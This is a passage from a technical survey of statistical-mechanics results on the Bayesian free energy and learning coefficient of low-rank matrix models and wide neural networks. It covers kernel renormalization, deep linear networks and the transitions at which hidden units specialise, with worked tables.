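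The information formula averages over truths drawn from the prior, which are never exactly zero, so the slope of ¼ at s = 1 does not by itself show that the posterior behaves there as if the truth were zero. Testing that idea requires computing the large-matrix free energy when Y is pure noise.

Write |u|² = Nρ. The prior then contributes ½(log ρ − ρ + 1) to the log evidence per parameter, and the squared signal in the likelihood contributes −sρ²/4. The remaining factor is an average over the directions of u, which has a known limit. As long as ρ√s ≤ 1, this average contributes +sρ²/4 and cancels the penalty exactly. For s ≤ 1 the best value is therefore ρ = 1, and the complexity term per parameter tends to zero. For s > 1, the posterior starts to align with the largest eigenvector of the noise, and the best ρ becomes (2√s − 1)/s. The complexity term per parameter is then

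¼ log s − ¾ + 1/√s − 1/(4s),

with slope ¼(1 − 1/√s)². This tends to ¼ as s grows, in agreement with λ/N for a zero truth.

| s | λ(n)/N, truth from the prior | λ(n)/N, truth zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.2025 |
| s → ∞ (λ/N) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At s = 0.5 only the large-matrix formula fits, since λ/N is four times too large for a truth from the prior. At s = 1 the slope for a truth from the prior is 0.25, which matches the learning coefficient of a zero truth only by coincidence, since the slope for a zero truth is still 0. At s = 4, λ/N = ½ is a fair approximation for a truth from the prior (14% too high), but for a zero truth λ/N is still four times too high. The slope comes within 1% of its limit at s = 50 for a truth from the prior and at s = 40,000 for a zero truth. So λ describes this posterior in both cases once s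 is large enough, but the zero truth, which is singular, needs far more data.

These numbers assume a large N, and at finite N the change at the threshold is gradual. If s is large, the order of the limits does not matter here, because every direction of u has about the same signal strength. The order did matter in the earlier regression example with eigenvalues 1/i², where the weakest directions required more and more data as d grew.

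*Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2017) proved the corresponding limit for rectangular matrices of fixed rank. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (2026) gives replica predictions for rank-one rectangular signals in noise whose entries may depend on each other but whose distribution is unchanged by rotations.

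### Factors with many columns

In the matrix version, an N × H matrix X with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 replaces the vector u, and the observation is √(s/N) XXᵀ plus the same noise. The model has d = NH parameters. Lelarge and Miolane's theorem covers any H that stays fixed as N grows, but a layer of a neural network can have a rank comparable to its width.

Barbier, Ko and Rahman (2024), in *A multiscale cavity method for sublinear-rank symmetric matrix factorization*, prove that the rank-one formula still gives the information per parameter when H grows more slowly than √(log N). The proof assumes, among other things, that the entries are bounded and independent and that there is at most one phase transition, at a signal strength that does not depend on the rank. For a million rows √(log N) is only 3.7, so the theorem covers only very slow growth in rank. They attribute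 this limit to their method and conjecture that the formula holds whenever H/N → 0. Pourkamali, Barbier and Macris (2023), in *Matrix Inference in Growing Rank Regimes*, had already derived the rank-one formulas for H growing as any power of N with exponent below 1, and they find that the behaviour changes only when H is proportional to N.

Let γ = H/N stay fixed. Any s > 0 now changes the whole eigenvalue distribution of the data, so there is no isolated eigenvalue to wait for. If the entries of X are Gaussian, rotating the signal does not change its distribution, and the evidence reduces to a known integral over rotations. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, give the resulting information per parameter as

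1/(8γ) + (1/(2γ)) ∬ ρ(x)ρ(y) log|x − y| dx dy,

where ρ is the limiting density of the eigenvalues of Y/√N. Mathematicians have proved this formula.

Its slope at large s also agrees with λ. Suppose γ ≤ 1. As s grows, a fraction γ of the eigenvalues spread out in proportion to √s, and the others stay bounded. For a random pair of eigenvalues, log|x − y| grows like ½ log s unless both stay bounded, which has probability (1 − γ)². The slope of the information per parameter is therefore

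(1/(4γ)) [1 − (1 − γ)²] = ½ − γ/4.

At fixed N and H, rotating the columns of X leaves XXᵀ unchanged. These rotations account for H(H − 1)/2 of the NH parameter directions, which don't contribute to λ, so λ = ½[NH − H(H − 1)/2] when the true matrix has rank H. As N and H grow with H/N = γ fixed, λ/(NH) approaches ½ − γ/4. With N = 1,000 and H = 500, λ is 187,625, compared with d/2 = NH/2 = 250,000.

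Once H exceeds about N/2, the parameters outnumber the distinct entries of the matrix. For H ≥ N, λ stops growing and equals N(N + 1)/4 for a truth from the prior. When H is much larger than N, the central limit theorem makes the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ nearly independent Gaussians with variance H, and the complexity term is approximately

(N²/4) log(1 + sH/N).

The number of columns matters here only through the signal variance, sH/N. If the prior variance shrinks to keep sH/N fixed, adding columns increases the number of parameters but adds almost no complexity.

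### Factors that are not Gaussian

For other priors and γ > 0, no proved formula covers every signal strength. Guilhem Semerjian conjectured that the Gaussian formula applies to every prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues proved that this cannot hold at every s for discrete priors. The information cannot exceed the prior's entropy, but the Gaussian formula does at large s.

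Their simulations suggest that the conjecture is nonetheless correct for weak signals. They used γ = ½ and matrices with up to 40 rows. They compared the exact error with that of an estimator that adjusts the eigenvalues of Y and keeps its eigenvectors. For weak signals, this estimator was about as good as the exact posterior, and the Gaussian formula matched the information. Beyond a critical s, the exact error fell much faster, and the drop became sharper as N increased, which suggests a jump in the limit of large N. Monte Carlo sampling did not find the better solution unless it started with enough information about the true X.

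Barbier, Camilli and colleagues propose a complete formula that uses the Gaussian result before the transition and a mean-field calculation after it. The formula matches the simulations but remains a conjecture. If it is correct, λ(n) for ±1 factors follows the Gaussian value at first and then drops sharply, as it did for the binary perceptron.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise*, change the noise instead of the factors. They study M × N matrices with rank H proportional to their size. Their analysis uses the smallest achievable error when both the factors and the noise are Gaussian. As the noise variance tends to zero, this squared error per entry divided by the variance tends to H(M + N − H)/(MN). Multiplying by MN/2 gives the slope of the information, H(M + N − H)/2, which equals Aoyagi and Watanabe's λ for r = H. Their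 simulated matrices had 2,000 rows, 2,000 columns and rank 600, so the limiting error ratio is 0.51 and λ is 1.02 million.

The same count limits how much corruption the algorithm can tolerate. When a fraction of the entries contains random errors and the rest are exact, the theory predicts that the algorithm cannot recover the matrix if this fraction exceeds 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Below that limit, recovery can depend on the size of the errors, and larger errors can help because they are easier to identify. The prediction relies on an unproved conjecture that the errors passed between the algorithm's steps behave like Gaussian noise. In simulations with 15% of the entries corrupted, the predicted and observed errors agreed closely at every iteration.

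## Bayesian neural networks whose width grows with the dataset

A network whose width is proportional to the number of data points, n, has far more weights than data, but its free energy is still fairly easy to calculate. In the theories below, the data adjust the prior over the network's outputs through at most one number per hidden layer.

### Infinite width at fixed n

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units. Unit i forms a weighted sum h_i of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function φ, and the output is (1/√N) Σ a_i φ(h_i). The weights have independent Gaussian priors, scaled so that h_i stays of order 1 whatever the input dimension. The output is then a sum of N independent terms, each of size about 1/√N. If N goes to infinity while the number n of training inputs stays fixed, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at those inputs jointly Gaussian. Their covariance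 matrix K is called the kernel, and its entry for inputs x and x′ is the average of φ(h(x))φ(h(x′)) over the weights. In this limit, which Radford Neal described in the 1990s, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Deeper networks have the same kind of limit, with a kernel computed layer by layer.

If the labels contain Gaussian noise with variance 1, the free energy follows from the ridge formula with K in place of sXXᵀ/d, and it is finite even though d is infinite. When the data come from the model itself, the expected complexity term is the average of ½ log det(I + K). This term is at most (n/2) log(1 + s), where s is the average variance of the output under the prior. For n = 1,000 and s = 1, the bound is 347 nats.

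The same upper bound applies at finite width, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. Even with a million weights, the complexity term in this example cannot exceed 347 nats. With n = 1,000, log n is 6.9, so the leading term λ log n exceeds this bound when λ is greater than about 50.

The behavior of λ(n) at large n depends on the order of the limits. If n grows while N stays fixed, λ(n) tends to the network's λ. If N goes to infinity first, λ(n) is determined by the eigenvalues of K and no longer depends on the number of weights. A nonlinear kernel usually has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, so λ(n) keeps growing with n, as it did for the power-law spectra, and does not converge to a finite λ.

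### Linear networks learn a scale

The Gaussian limit holds only when n is much smaller than N. Deep linear networks, which omit φ, are the simplest case for studying what changes when n and N are comparable. One with L hidden layers computes f(x) = θ·x, where the coefficient vector θ is the product of its L + 1 weight matrices.

In a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights a, θ is Gaussian with variance proportional to u = |a|²/N. The prior over θ is therefore a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in u. Under the prior, u has mean 1 and typically differs from 1 by about √(2/N). The log prior density at u is lower than at u = 1 by about (N/2)(u − 1 − log u) nats. As N grows, a fixed number of observations cannot outweigh this penalty, but a number proportional to N can.

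Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved networks of any fixed depth in this way. They integrate out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and each hidden layer multiplies the kernel by a scalar. This is kernel renormalization. Suppose that every hidden layer has width N, that the weights have variance 1 before the scaling by width, and that the network must fit the labels exactly. All the scalars then have the same value u, and the free energy is, up to terms that do not depend on N or L,

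min over u of (LN/2)(u − 1 − log u) + (n/2)(L log u + r/u^L).

The first part is the cost of changing the scalars, and the second is the Gaussian-process free energy with the kernel multiplied by u^L. The number r = yᵀK_0⁻¹y/n, with K_0 = XXᵀ/N_0 for N_0 inputs, compares the squared size of the labels with what the prior expects. At the minimum,

u − 1 = (n/N)(r/u^L − 1).

If n/N tends to 0, or if r = 1, then u = 1 and the Gaussian process is correct. Otherwise u moves the scale of the prior towards that of the labels. The mean prediction stays the same as in the Gaussian process, and the variance of the predictions is multiplied by u^L. Li and Sompolinsky assume no particular distribution for the inputs or labels. They require n < N_0 so that an exact fit exists, but n can exceed N. When n > N, the output weights alone cannot fit the data, so the hidden weights have to adapt.

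### The exact evidence and the role of depth

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) derives the exact evidence for any depth, any widths and any n up to N_0, when the network has one output and the labels have no noise. For a given architecture, this evidence depends on the labels only through the length of θ*, the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data.

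Their formula has a simple probabilistic origin. Under the prior, the squared length of the part of θ that the n inputs can reveal is a constant times a product of L + 1 independent chi-squared variables. These have n, N_1, …, N_L degrees of freedom, where N_1, …, N_L are the hidden widths. The density of such a product is a Meijer G-function, a special function defined by an integral over gamma functions. Up to a factor that all architectures share, the evidence is

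|θ*|^(−n) G(|θ*|²/(4M); n/2, N_1/2, …, N_L/2) / [Γ(N_1/2) ⋯ Γ(N_L/2)],

where 4M is the product of 2σ²/N_ℓ over ℓ = 0, …, L, and σ² is the weight variance before scaling.

Hanin and Zlokapa then let n, N_0 and N grow together. At fixed depth, this gives the same u as before. When n = N and σ² = 1, the equation for u reduces to u^(L+1) = r. The table uses r = 4, which means the labels are twice as large as expected under the prior. It omits terms that are the same at every depth.

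| Hidden layers L | Kernel scale u^L | Free energy per observation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 3.03 | 1.299 |
| 9 | 3.48 | 1.243 |
| 99 | 3.95 | 1.198 |
| ∞ | 4.00 | 1.193 |

With n = N = 1,000, a network with one hidden layer falls 307 nats short of the limit. Hanin and Zlokapa prove more generally that if σ² = 1 regardless of the data, wide linear networks have the highest evidence at infinite depth, and the evidence at any fixed depth is lower by a factor exponential in N unless r = 1.

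"Infinite" here means a depth proportional to the width. In the example, the shortfall is about 480/(L + 1) nats, so it falls to around one nat only with hundreds of layers. At greater depths, the ratio of depth to width affects the evidence only by a bounded factor, and the best ratio depends on the data.

Depth helps because each layer contributes its own random scale, which adds about 2/N to the variance of the log of the overall scale. A deeper network therefore has a broader prior on the scale and a smaller free-energy penalty for matching the labels. If the width goes to infinity first, this variance is zero at every fixed depth, and depth has no effect on the evidence. Hanin and Zlokapa stress that the limits of depth, width and sample size do not commute.

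The whole benefit comes from learning one number, though. In the example, ordinary ridge regression also reaches 1.193 nats if the analyst sets the prior variance to 4 instead of 1. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that tuning σ² to maximize the evidence gives the same predictions at every depth. Linear networks can represent the same functions at every depth, so the theorem gives no direct reason to prefer deep nonlinear networks.

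The learning coefficient λ barely appears in these results. If the true θ is nonzero, small changes to the first layer can move θ in any direction, so λ = N_0/2 at every width and depth, as in ordinary regression. But n is below N_0 here, so the data never determine all the directions that contribute to λ. The expansions of the log evidence contain a term (n/2) log(n/2), which resembles BIC's penalty but has the opposite sign. This term is the same for every architecture, so it cancels when one compares networks.

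If the true θ is zero, λ is half the smallest of N_0, N_1, …, N_L, and the multiplicity m is the number of layers that tie for the smallest. The G-function's parameters are these widths divided by two, except that n/2 replaces N_0/2 until the inputs span the whole space. For very small z, the function behaves like z raised to the smallest parameter, so λ would enter as the exponent. Labels of ordinary size keep |θ*| away from zero, so the evidence depends jointly on all the G-function's parameters.

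### Nonlinear networks

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, derived a similar formula for one hidden layer with a nonlinear φ. They call the function to be minimized an effective action. In the notation used here,

F_n ≈ min over q of (N/2)(q − 1 − log q) + F_GP(qK),

where F_GP(qK) is the Gaussian-process free energy with its kernel multiplied by q. The derivation treats a weighted sum of one unit's outputs over the n training inputs as Gaussian. A generalized central limit theorem supports this step, and Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact for functions φ that average to zero. They also give a formula for deeper networks, which they describe as approximate.

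Because q = 1 is always an option, the formula implies that, to leading order, finite width never lowers the evidence. It can still increase the test error. With noiseless labels, let r now be yᵀK⁻¹y/n for the nonlinear kernel. If r is above 1, then q is also above 1, and the predictions of a finite network vary more around the same mean. A narrower network then has higher evidence, but the average squared error of a network drawn from its posterior is also higher. If r is below 1, the narrower network has higher evidence and lower average error. Pacelli and colleagues sampled networks trained on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and confirmed that r determines whether width helps.

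For deep networks, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, propose an explicit approximation. In a finite network, the kernel at each layer is random, because it averages over N units instead of infinitely many. In a linear network its distribution is exactly a Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared. Baglioni and colleagues assume that each layer's fluctuations, carried forward to the last layer, also act like Wishart fluctuations in a nonlinear network. The free energy becomes

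F_n ≈ min over q_1, …, q_L of (N/2) Σ (q_ℓ − 1 − log q_ℓ) + F_GP(q_1 ⋯ q_L K).

At most one scalar per layer describes what the network learns. These scalars are equal when all widths are equal. With several outputs or convolutional layers, small matrices replace the scalars.

Under the prior, each q_ℓ lies within about √(2/N) of 1, but the data can move it by an amount that does not shrink with N. The approximation must therefore give accurate probabilities for these large deviations, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy for typical networks. Baglioni and colleagues estimated these probabilities by sampling networks from the prior, and the estimates approached the theoretical curve as n and N grew.

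These scalars describe the network's outputs, not its hidden layers. In one experiment with mean-field scaling, which shrinks the output further as the width grows, the last hidden layer clearly separated the two classes. The formula still predicted the test error, although it only rescales the original kernel.

Every term in the formula is of order n when n and N grow together. The formula has no λ log n term and does not include the number of weights. The eigenvalues of the rescaled kernel take the place of BIC's parameter count.

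### Sampling tests and two kinds of deviation

Baglioni and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with samples from the posteriors of real networks, using up to about ten hidden layers and about 1,000 training examples. Many of the networks had 200 units per layer, so the deepest of these had more than 360,000 weights. The tasks were to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and to learn a linear rule from Gaussian inputs. Each point in the comparison took around ten million sampling steps.

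The predicted training and test errors agreed well with the samples, especially when n/N was at most about 1. The infinite-width theory became increasingly inaccurate as depth or n/N grew, and often predicted the wrong trend. These comparisons test predictions derived from the effective action, not the value of the free energy.

One systematic deviation appeared on Gaussian data at n/N = 2.5, the largest ratio in these experiments, and grew gradually with depth. For networks with the error function as φ, the predicted test error was off by at most 5–8%. A plausible cause is that small errors in the Wishart approximation accumulate from layer to layer.

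The other deviation occurred on CIFAR-10, at n/N = 2.5 and with rectified linear units. Both training and test error suddenly dropped below the prediction once the network had six or more hidden layers. The sampler first settled into a state that matched the theory, sometimes for millions of steps, then moved to one with lower error, and Baglioni and colleagues never saw it return. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became sharper when n and N grew together, so the drop is unlikely to be a sampling error or an effect of small n and N.

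The state the theory describes therefore seems to be only metastable there, like the solution where message passing gets stuck for the binary perceptron. If so, the formula overestimates the free energy, because most of the true posterior's mass is elsewhere. No known mechanism explains the transition. The tests support the one-scalar description at moderate depth and n/N, but not when both are large.

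### When ridge regression is as good as the full posterior

If the labels come from a network drawn from the student's own prior, their scale is already right, so each scalar stays at 1 and the formula predicts no leading-order difference from a Gaussian process. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) reached a similar conclusion by the replica method in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*. They studied Bayes-optimal students of deep random networks with Gaussian inputs, letting the number of inputs, all the widths and n grow in proportion.

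In this regime the student learns only the best linear approximation to the teacher. Each hidden unit's output φ(h) is the sum of a multiple of h and a remainder uncorrelated with h. With so few data, the remainder is indistinguishable from independent noise, so the network has the same Bayes-optimal error as a noisy linear model. Cui and colleagues find that ridge regression achieves this error if its penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio of that linear model, with the remainder counted as noise. Kernel regression with a suitable penalty achieves it too. For classification, logistic regression had an error rate within about 0.0001 of the optimum in their example, and ridge classification was within about 0.001.

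Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved the equivalence for smooth, odd functions φ with bounded first and second derivatives. They remove one layer at a time, adding the right amount of noise at each step. Their theorem covers both the optimal error and the mutual information between the data and the weights, which is the expected complexity term. With all widths equal to N, the approximation error per observation is at most of order (1 + √(n/N) + n/N)/√N. This bound vanishes whenever n grows more slowly than N^(3/2), so the equivalence extends somewhat beyond the proportional limit.

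The theorem lets us calculate the complexity term of a nonlinear network from the earlier ridge formula. For example, take a network with one hidden layer, the error function as φ, and independent standard Gaussian inputs. The linear part of its output has variance 4/(3π) = 0.424, and the remainder has variance 0.040. If the label noise has variance 0.04, the equivalent linear model has noise variance 0.08 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.3.

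| n/N_0 | Learning the linear part (nats per observation) | Unlearned remainder (nats per observation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The remainder adds ½ log(0.08/0.04) = 0.35 nats per observation to the free energy, because the student cannot predict it, although someone who knew the teacher's weights could. As n/N_0 grows, the linear part adds less per observation, and its contribution to λ(n) tends to N_0/2. The remainder contributes 0.35n to λ(n), so the complexity term stays proportional to n even after the student has learned the linear part almost perfectly.

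This growth cannot continue once n far exceeds the number of weights, because at fixed width λ(n) tends to λ, which is at most d/2. Cui and colleagues' simulations also suggest that linear and kernel methods stop being optimal when n is of order N², the same order as the number of weights.

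## Neural networks with about as many parameters as data points

The nonlinear part of a network's output acts as noise when n is proportional to the network's width, but becomes learnable once n is comparable to the number of weights. A network with one hidden layer, N_0 inputs and N hidden units has about d = N·N_0 weights. If N and N_0 grow at a fixed ratio, keeping the sample ratio α = n/d fixed makes n grow like N_0². In this regime the posterior can change abruptly, and λ(n) can rise to about twice λ before it settles.

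The unknown is now a full N × N_0 matrix whose rank grows with N. The replica method's matrix of overlaps between hidden units has N² entries, about as many as there are observations, so Laplace's method no longer applies directly.

### Hidden units that square their input

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved the case in which each hidden unit outputs the square of its weighted sum. If the units have weight vectors w_1, …, w_N, the network's output is xᵀSx/N_0, where

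S = (w_1w_1ᵀ + … + w_Nw_Nᵀ)/N.

The labels depend on the weights only through S and are linear in S, so learning the network becomes a linear regression whose unknown is a matrix. The entries of S are not independent, so the formula uses the error of estimating a whole matrix from a noisy copy. The theory of growing-rank factorization gives this error.

Let F be the remaining squared error in S, divided by N_0, and let Δ be the noise variance of the rescaled labels. A new label then has predictive variance Δ + 2F. The n observations are as informative as one direct copy of S with signal strength r, where

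r = 4n / [N_0²(Δ + 2F)] and F = 1/r − (4π²/(3r²)) ∫ ρ(y)³ dy.

Here ρ is the eigenvalue density of S plus symmetric Gaussian noise of strength 1/r. Solving the two equations together gives the Bayes-optimal error.

Without noise, the error reaches zero at n ≈ N_0N − N²/2 if N is at most N_0, and at n ≈ N_0²/2 for wider networks. Maillard and colleagues point out that this is the number of free entries in S. By the earlier count for symmetric factorization, it is also, to leading order, twice the learning coefficient λ of the same network with noisy labels. A network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units has 20,000 weights, but λ is 7,525, and about 15,000 noiseless observations determine S.

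For hidden layers much narrower than the input, they give the error in closed form, and one can calculate λ(n) from it. If the noise variance equals the signal variance, the student learns nothing about S to leading order until α = 1, where λ(n) is 0.35d. λ(n) reaches 0.51d at α = 2, peaks at about 0.52d, and then falls towards λ, which is d/2 in this limit.

Maillard and colleagues derived their result with the replica method and sketched a proof that depended on two conjectures. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) completed a proof in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*. They first show that replacing the suitably scaled matrices xxᵀ − I with symmetric Gaussian matrices does not change the limiting free energy. They then adapt the earlier proof for teacher–student models with independent weights, replacing the single-weight problem with matrix denoising. Their theorem for the network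 excludes the case where N/N_0 tends to exactly 1 and requires a little extra noise on the output, though they expect that the noise condition can be relaxed.

### When hidden units become identifiable

In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extend the calculation to general activation functions φ. They split the network's output into components by expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution.

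The linear component depends on a vector with N_0 entries, which N_0² observations determine almost perfectly. The quadratic component depends on a symmetric matrix with about N_0²/2 entries, which the data determine partially. The cubic component involves about N_0³/6 numbers, far too many to learn separately, so the student can learn this component only by finding the weights that generate it.

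With little data, the student learns the linear and quadratic components and treats the rest as noise. Its hidden units have almost no overlap with the teacher's, and the free energy is the same for Gaussian weights as for weights of ±1. Above a critical sample ratio, individual student units align with individual teacher units. This specialisation also occurs in committee machines with two hidden units.

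The transition is easiest to calculate for an odd activation function, which has no quadratic component. With Gaussian hidden weights, all output weights equal to 1 and label noise Δ, their formula gives an expected complexity term per weight of

min over q of (α/2) log(1 + [g(1) − g(q)]/Δ) − ½[q + log(1 − q)].

Here q is the overlap between a student unit and its teacher unit, and g(q) measures how much of the cubic and higher components the student can predict at that overlap. The first term penalizes unpredictable labels, and the second penalizes aligning the weights. If φ is the error function, g(q) = (2/π)[arcsin(2q/3) − 2q/3].

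The table uses this φ with Δ = 0.04, as in the earlier example where the unlearned remainder added 0.35 nats per observation.

| Observations per weight, α | Overlap q | Generalization error (nats) | λ(n)/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.35 |
| just below 3.06 | 0 | 0.347 | 1.06 |
| just above 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.230 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| α → ∞ | 1 | 1/(2α) | 0.50 |

The comparison with λ is inferred from the formula; Barbier and colleagues do not state it. The Fisher matrix at a typical teacher is invertible here, so the local learning coefficient at the teacher's parameter is d/2. Just before the transition, λ(n) is more than twice this value, because each new label adds as much to the free energy as the first while n keeps growing. Just after specialisation, λ(n) is still 41% above d/2. At α = 1.44, λ(n) equals d/2, but this is a coincidence, because the posterior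 there has no information about individual units to leading order.

But λ can be accurate without specialisation. In the quadratic network with Gaussian weights, λ(n) approaches λ without any alignment. The rotations of the hidden units, which λ already leaves out, have about N²/2 dimensions, so their volume affects the free energy at leading order and prevents specialisation at any α. If the weights are ±1, the only remaining symmetries are permutations and sign changes, which contribute negligibly to the free energy and do not prevent specialisation.

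### Which units and layers specialise first

A unit with a large output weight has a stronger effect on the labels, so the student needs less data to identify it. When the output weights take two magnitudes, Barbier and colleagues find two transitions, and the units with larger weights specialise first. Gaussian output weights produce a continuous sequence of transitions, which spreads the changes in λ(n) over a range of sample ratios.

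*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) treats deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the layer nearest the input specialises first, and the second layer cannot align until the first has begun to. In one example with Gaussian output weights, the second layer begins to specialise at about 3.7 observations per weight. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix.

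For three or more hidden layers, the analysis covers only activation functions without linear or quadratic components. All layers then specialise at the same sample ratio, but the overlap is smaller in layers further from the input. Learning a deeper teacher also takes more data per layer.

### How reliable the formulas are

The theory assumes that, for a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of posterior samples are jointly Gaussian. In a test with 300 inputs and rectified linear units, the Gaussian prediction for the joint moment generating function had an average relative error of 1.5%. The theory also assumes that a student unit can align with only one teacher unit. If the activation has a quadratic component, the theory replaces the distribution of the quadratic matrix with a simpler one that has the same second moment.

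Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the result for one hidden layer is exact when the quadratic component is zero, as in the table, and give a partial proof. They cannot say whether it is exact otherwise. For purely quadratic networks narrower than the input, their numerical solution wrongly predicted specialisation, though the predicted free energy was within about 1% of the correct value. The error may be numerical, because the free energy hardly changes with the overlap here.

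They compared the theory with posterior samples from networks that had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. When they started the sampler at the teacher's weights, the samples' errors and overlaps closely matched those of the specialised solution. Such a run can confirm the properties of the specialised state, but it can't show that this state holds most of the posterior's mass. That conclusion relies on the calculated free energies.

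The inputs don't have to be Gaussian. The theory was accurate for small images of handwritten digits with labels from a random network, except when data were scarce. Barbier and colleagues attribute that discrepancy to a few very large eigenvalues in the covariance of the images.

### Why training can miss the specialised state

In the formula for odd activations, a small overlap q adds about q²/4 nats per weight to the free energy and subtracts a term proportional to q³. The unspecialised state is therefore a local minimum at every fixed α, even when the specialised state has a much lower free energy. A training algorithm that starts with random weights can get stuck there.

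Barbier and colleagues observed this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampler, and with the standard optimiser ADAM. When the output weights were all equal or took only a few values, both methods quickly reached a plateau, and the time needed to leave it grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The results for Gaussian output weights were inconclusive. With two hidden layers, the sampler got stuck in a state where only the first layer had specialised.

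A wider student can reduce the error without specialising. For rectified linear units, ADAM's error levelled off at twice the unspecialised Bayesian error when the student had 100 hidden units, the same number as the teacher. With 500 units, the student still did not specialise, but its error was about 6/5 of that Bayesian error, as the theory predicts for an average of five posterior samples.

### Unequal units and students of a different width

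Specialisation can occur over a wide range of sample sizes when the teacher's output weights differ greatly. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study output weights proportional to i^(−β) with β above ½, for activations without a quadratic component. As n grows, the student learns the teacher's units one at a time. When it has learned k_c of them, the mean squared error is of order k_cN_0/n.

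With fixed label noise and a small error, λ(n) is therefore of order k_cN_0, the number of weights in the units learned so far. This is also an inference. Until the student has learned every unit, k_c grows like (n/N_0)^(1/(2β)), so λ(n) grows like n^(1/(2β)), as it does in a regression with eigenvalues i^(−2β). λ(n) is of the same order as d only when n is well above N^(2β)N_0. For β = 1, 100 hidden units and 200 inputs, N^(2β)N_0 is two million observations, or 100 per weight, ignoring constants.

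Nguyen and Barbier derive these results by removing one hidden unit at a time and assuming that the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian. Their simulations matched the predicted errors and overlaps, but they do not test the value of k_c because the sampler started with the learnable units set to the teacher's.

Nobody appears to have published an exact free energy for a Bayesian student wider than its teacher in this regime. Recent work on such students mostly concerns training. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) shows that for quadratic networks the best regularised fit does not depend on the student's width once that width is at least N_0, provided the regularisation is adjusted to match. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) analyses gradient-based training when the student and teacher widths can differ. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of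 extensive-width neural networks* (2026) analyses training on a stream of new examples when the widths are equal.

The learning coefficient of a quadratic network, by contrast, does depend on the student's width. Suppose the teacher has H hidden units, with H below N_0, and the student has N ≥ H units and a fixed Gaussian prior. Extending the earlier volume calculation gives

λ = ½[N_0H − H(H − 1)/2] + ¼(N_0 − H)(N − H).

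The second term comes from the surplus units, whose weights need only be of order ε^(1/4) because the network squares them. With 200 inputs and a teacher with 100 hidden units, λ is 7,525 for a student with 100 hidden units, 10,025 with 200 and 17,525 with 500. The two results are compatible because the best regularised fit is a single point at a given sample ratio, not a limit of large n.

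## Free energy of very wide two-layer networks as a function of the weight distribution

In a network with one hidden layer, the order of the neurons does not affect the output. If each neuron has a fixed number of weights as the number of neurons N grows, a distribution over the weights of one neuron describes the whole network. The free energy is then approximately N times the minimum of a convex function of that distribution. For a teacher with few neurons, this minimum contains no term like λ log n, so λ can only appear in smaller corrections.

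### From N neurons to one distribution

Let the output be the average f(x) = (1/N) Σ h(θ_i, x), where θ_i lists the D weights of neuron i. Usually h(θ, x) = a φ(w·x), with an output weight a, input weights w and a nonlinearity φ. The neurons have independent priors with the same density p_0, and the network has d = ND parameters. Let μ be the distribution of the neurons' weights, which gives the fraction of neurons in each region of weight space. The output is the average of h over μ, so the sample loss L_n depends on the weights only through μ.

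To find the prior probability of a given μ, we divide the weight space into cells, where cell c has prior probability p_c and contains a fraction μ_c of the neurons. The cell counts follow a multinomial distribution, and Stirling's formula gives their probability as roughly exp(−N Σ μ_c log(μ_c/p_c)). As the cells shrink, the sum becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ|p_0). This is Sanov's theorem, which *Large deviations for randomly connected neural networks* (2015) states for independent draws from a very general class of distributions.

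The likelihood is exp(−nL_n(μ)). The most favourable μ dominates the evidence, so

F_n ≈ N min over μ of [(n/N) L_n(μ) + KL(μ|p_0)].

The ratio β = n/N acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger β gives the loss more weight relative to the prior. If N goes to infinity at fixed n, β tends to 0 and μ stays at the prior, so the network learns nothing. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same imbalance when they approximated the posterior with a simpler distribution. They had to rescale the divergence from the prior according to the ratio of observations to neurons to balance it with the likelihood. At fixed β, n grows in proportion to N, and therefore also to d.

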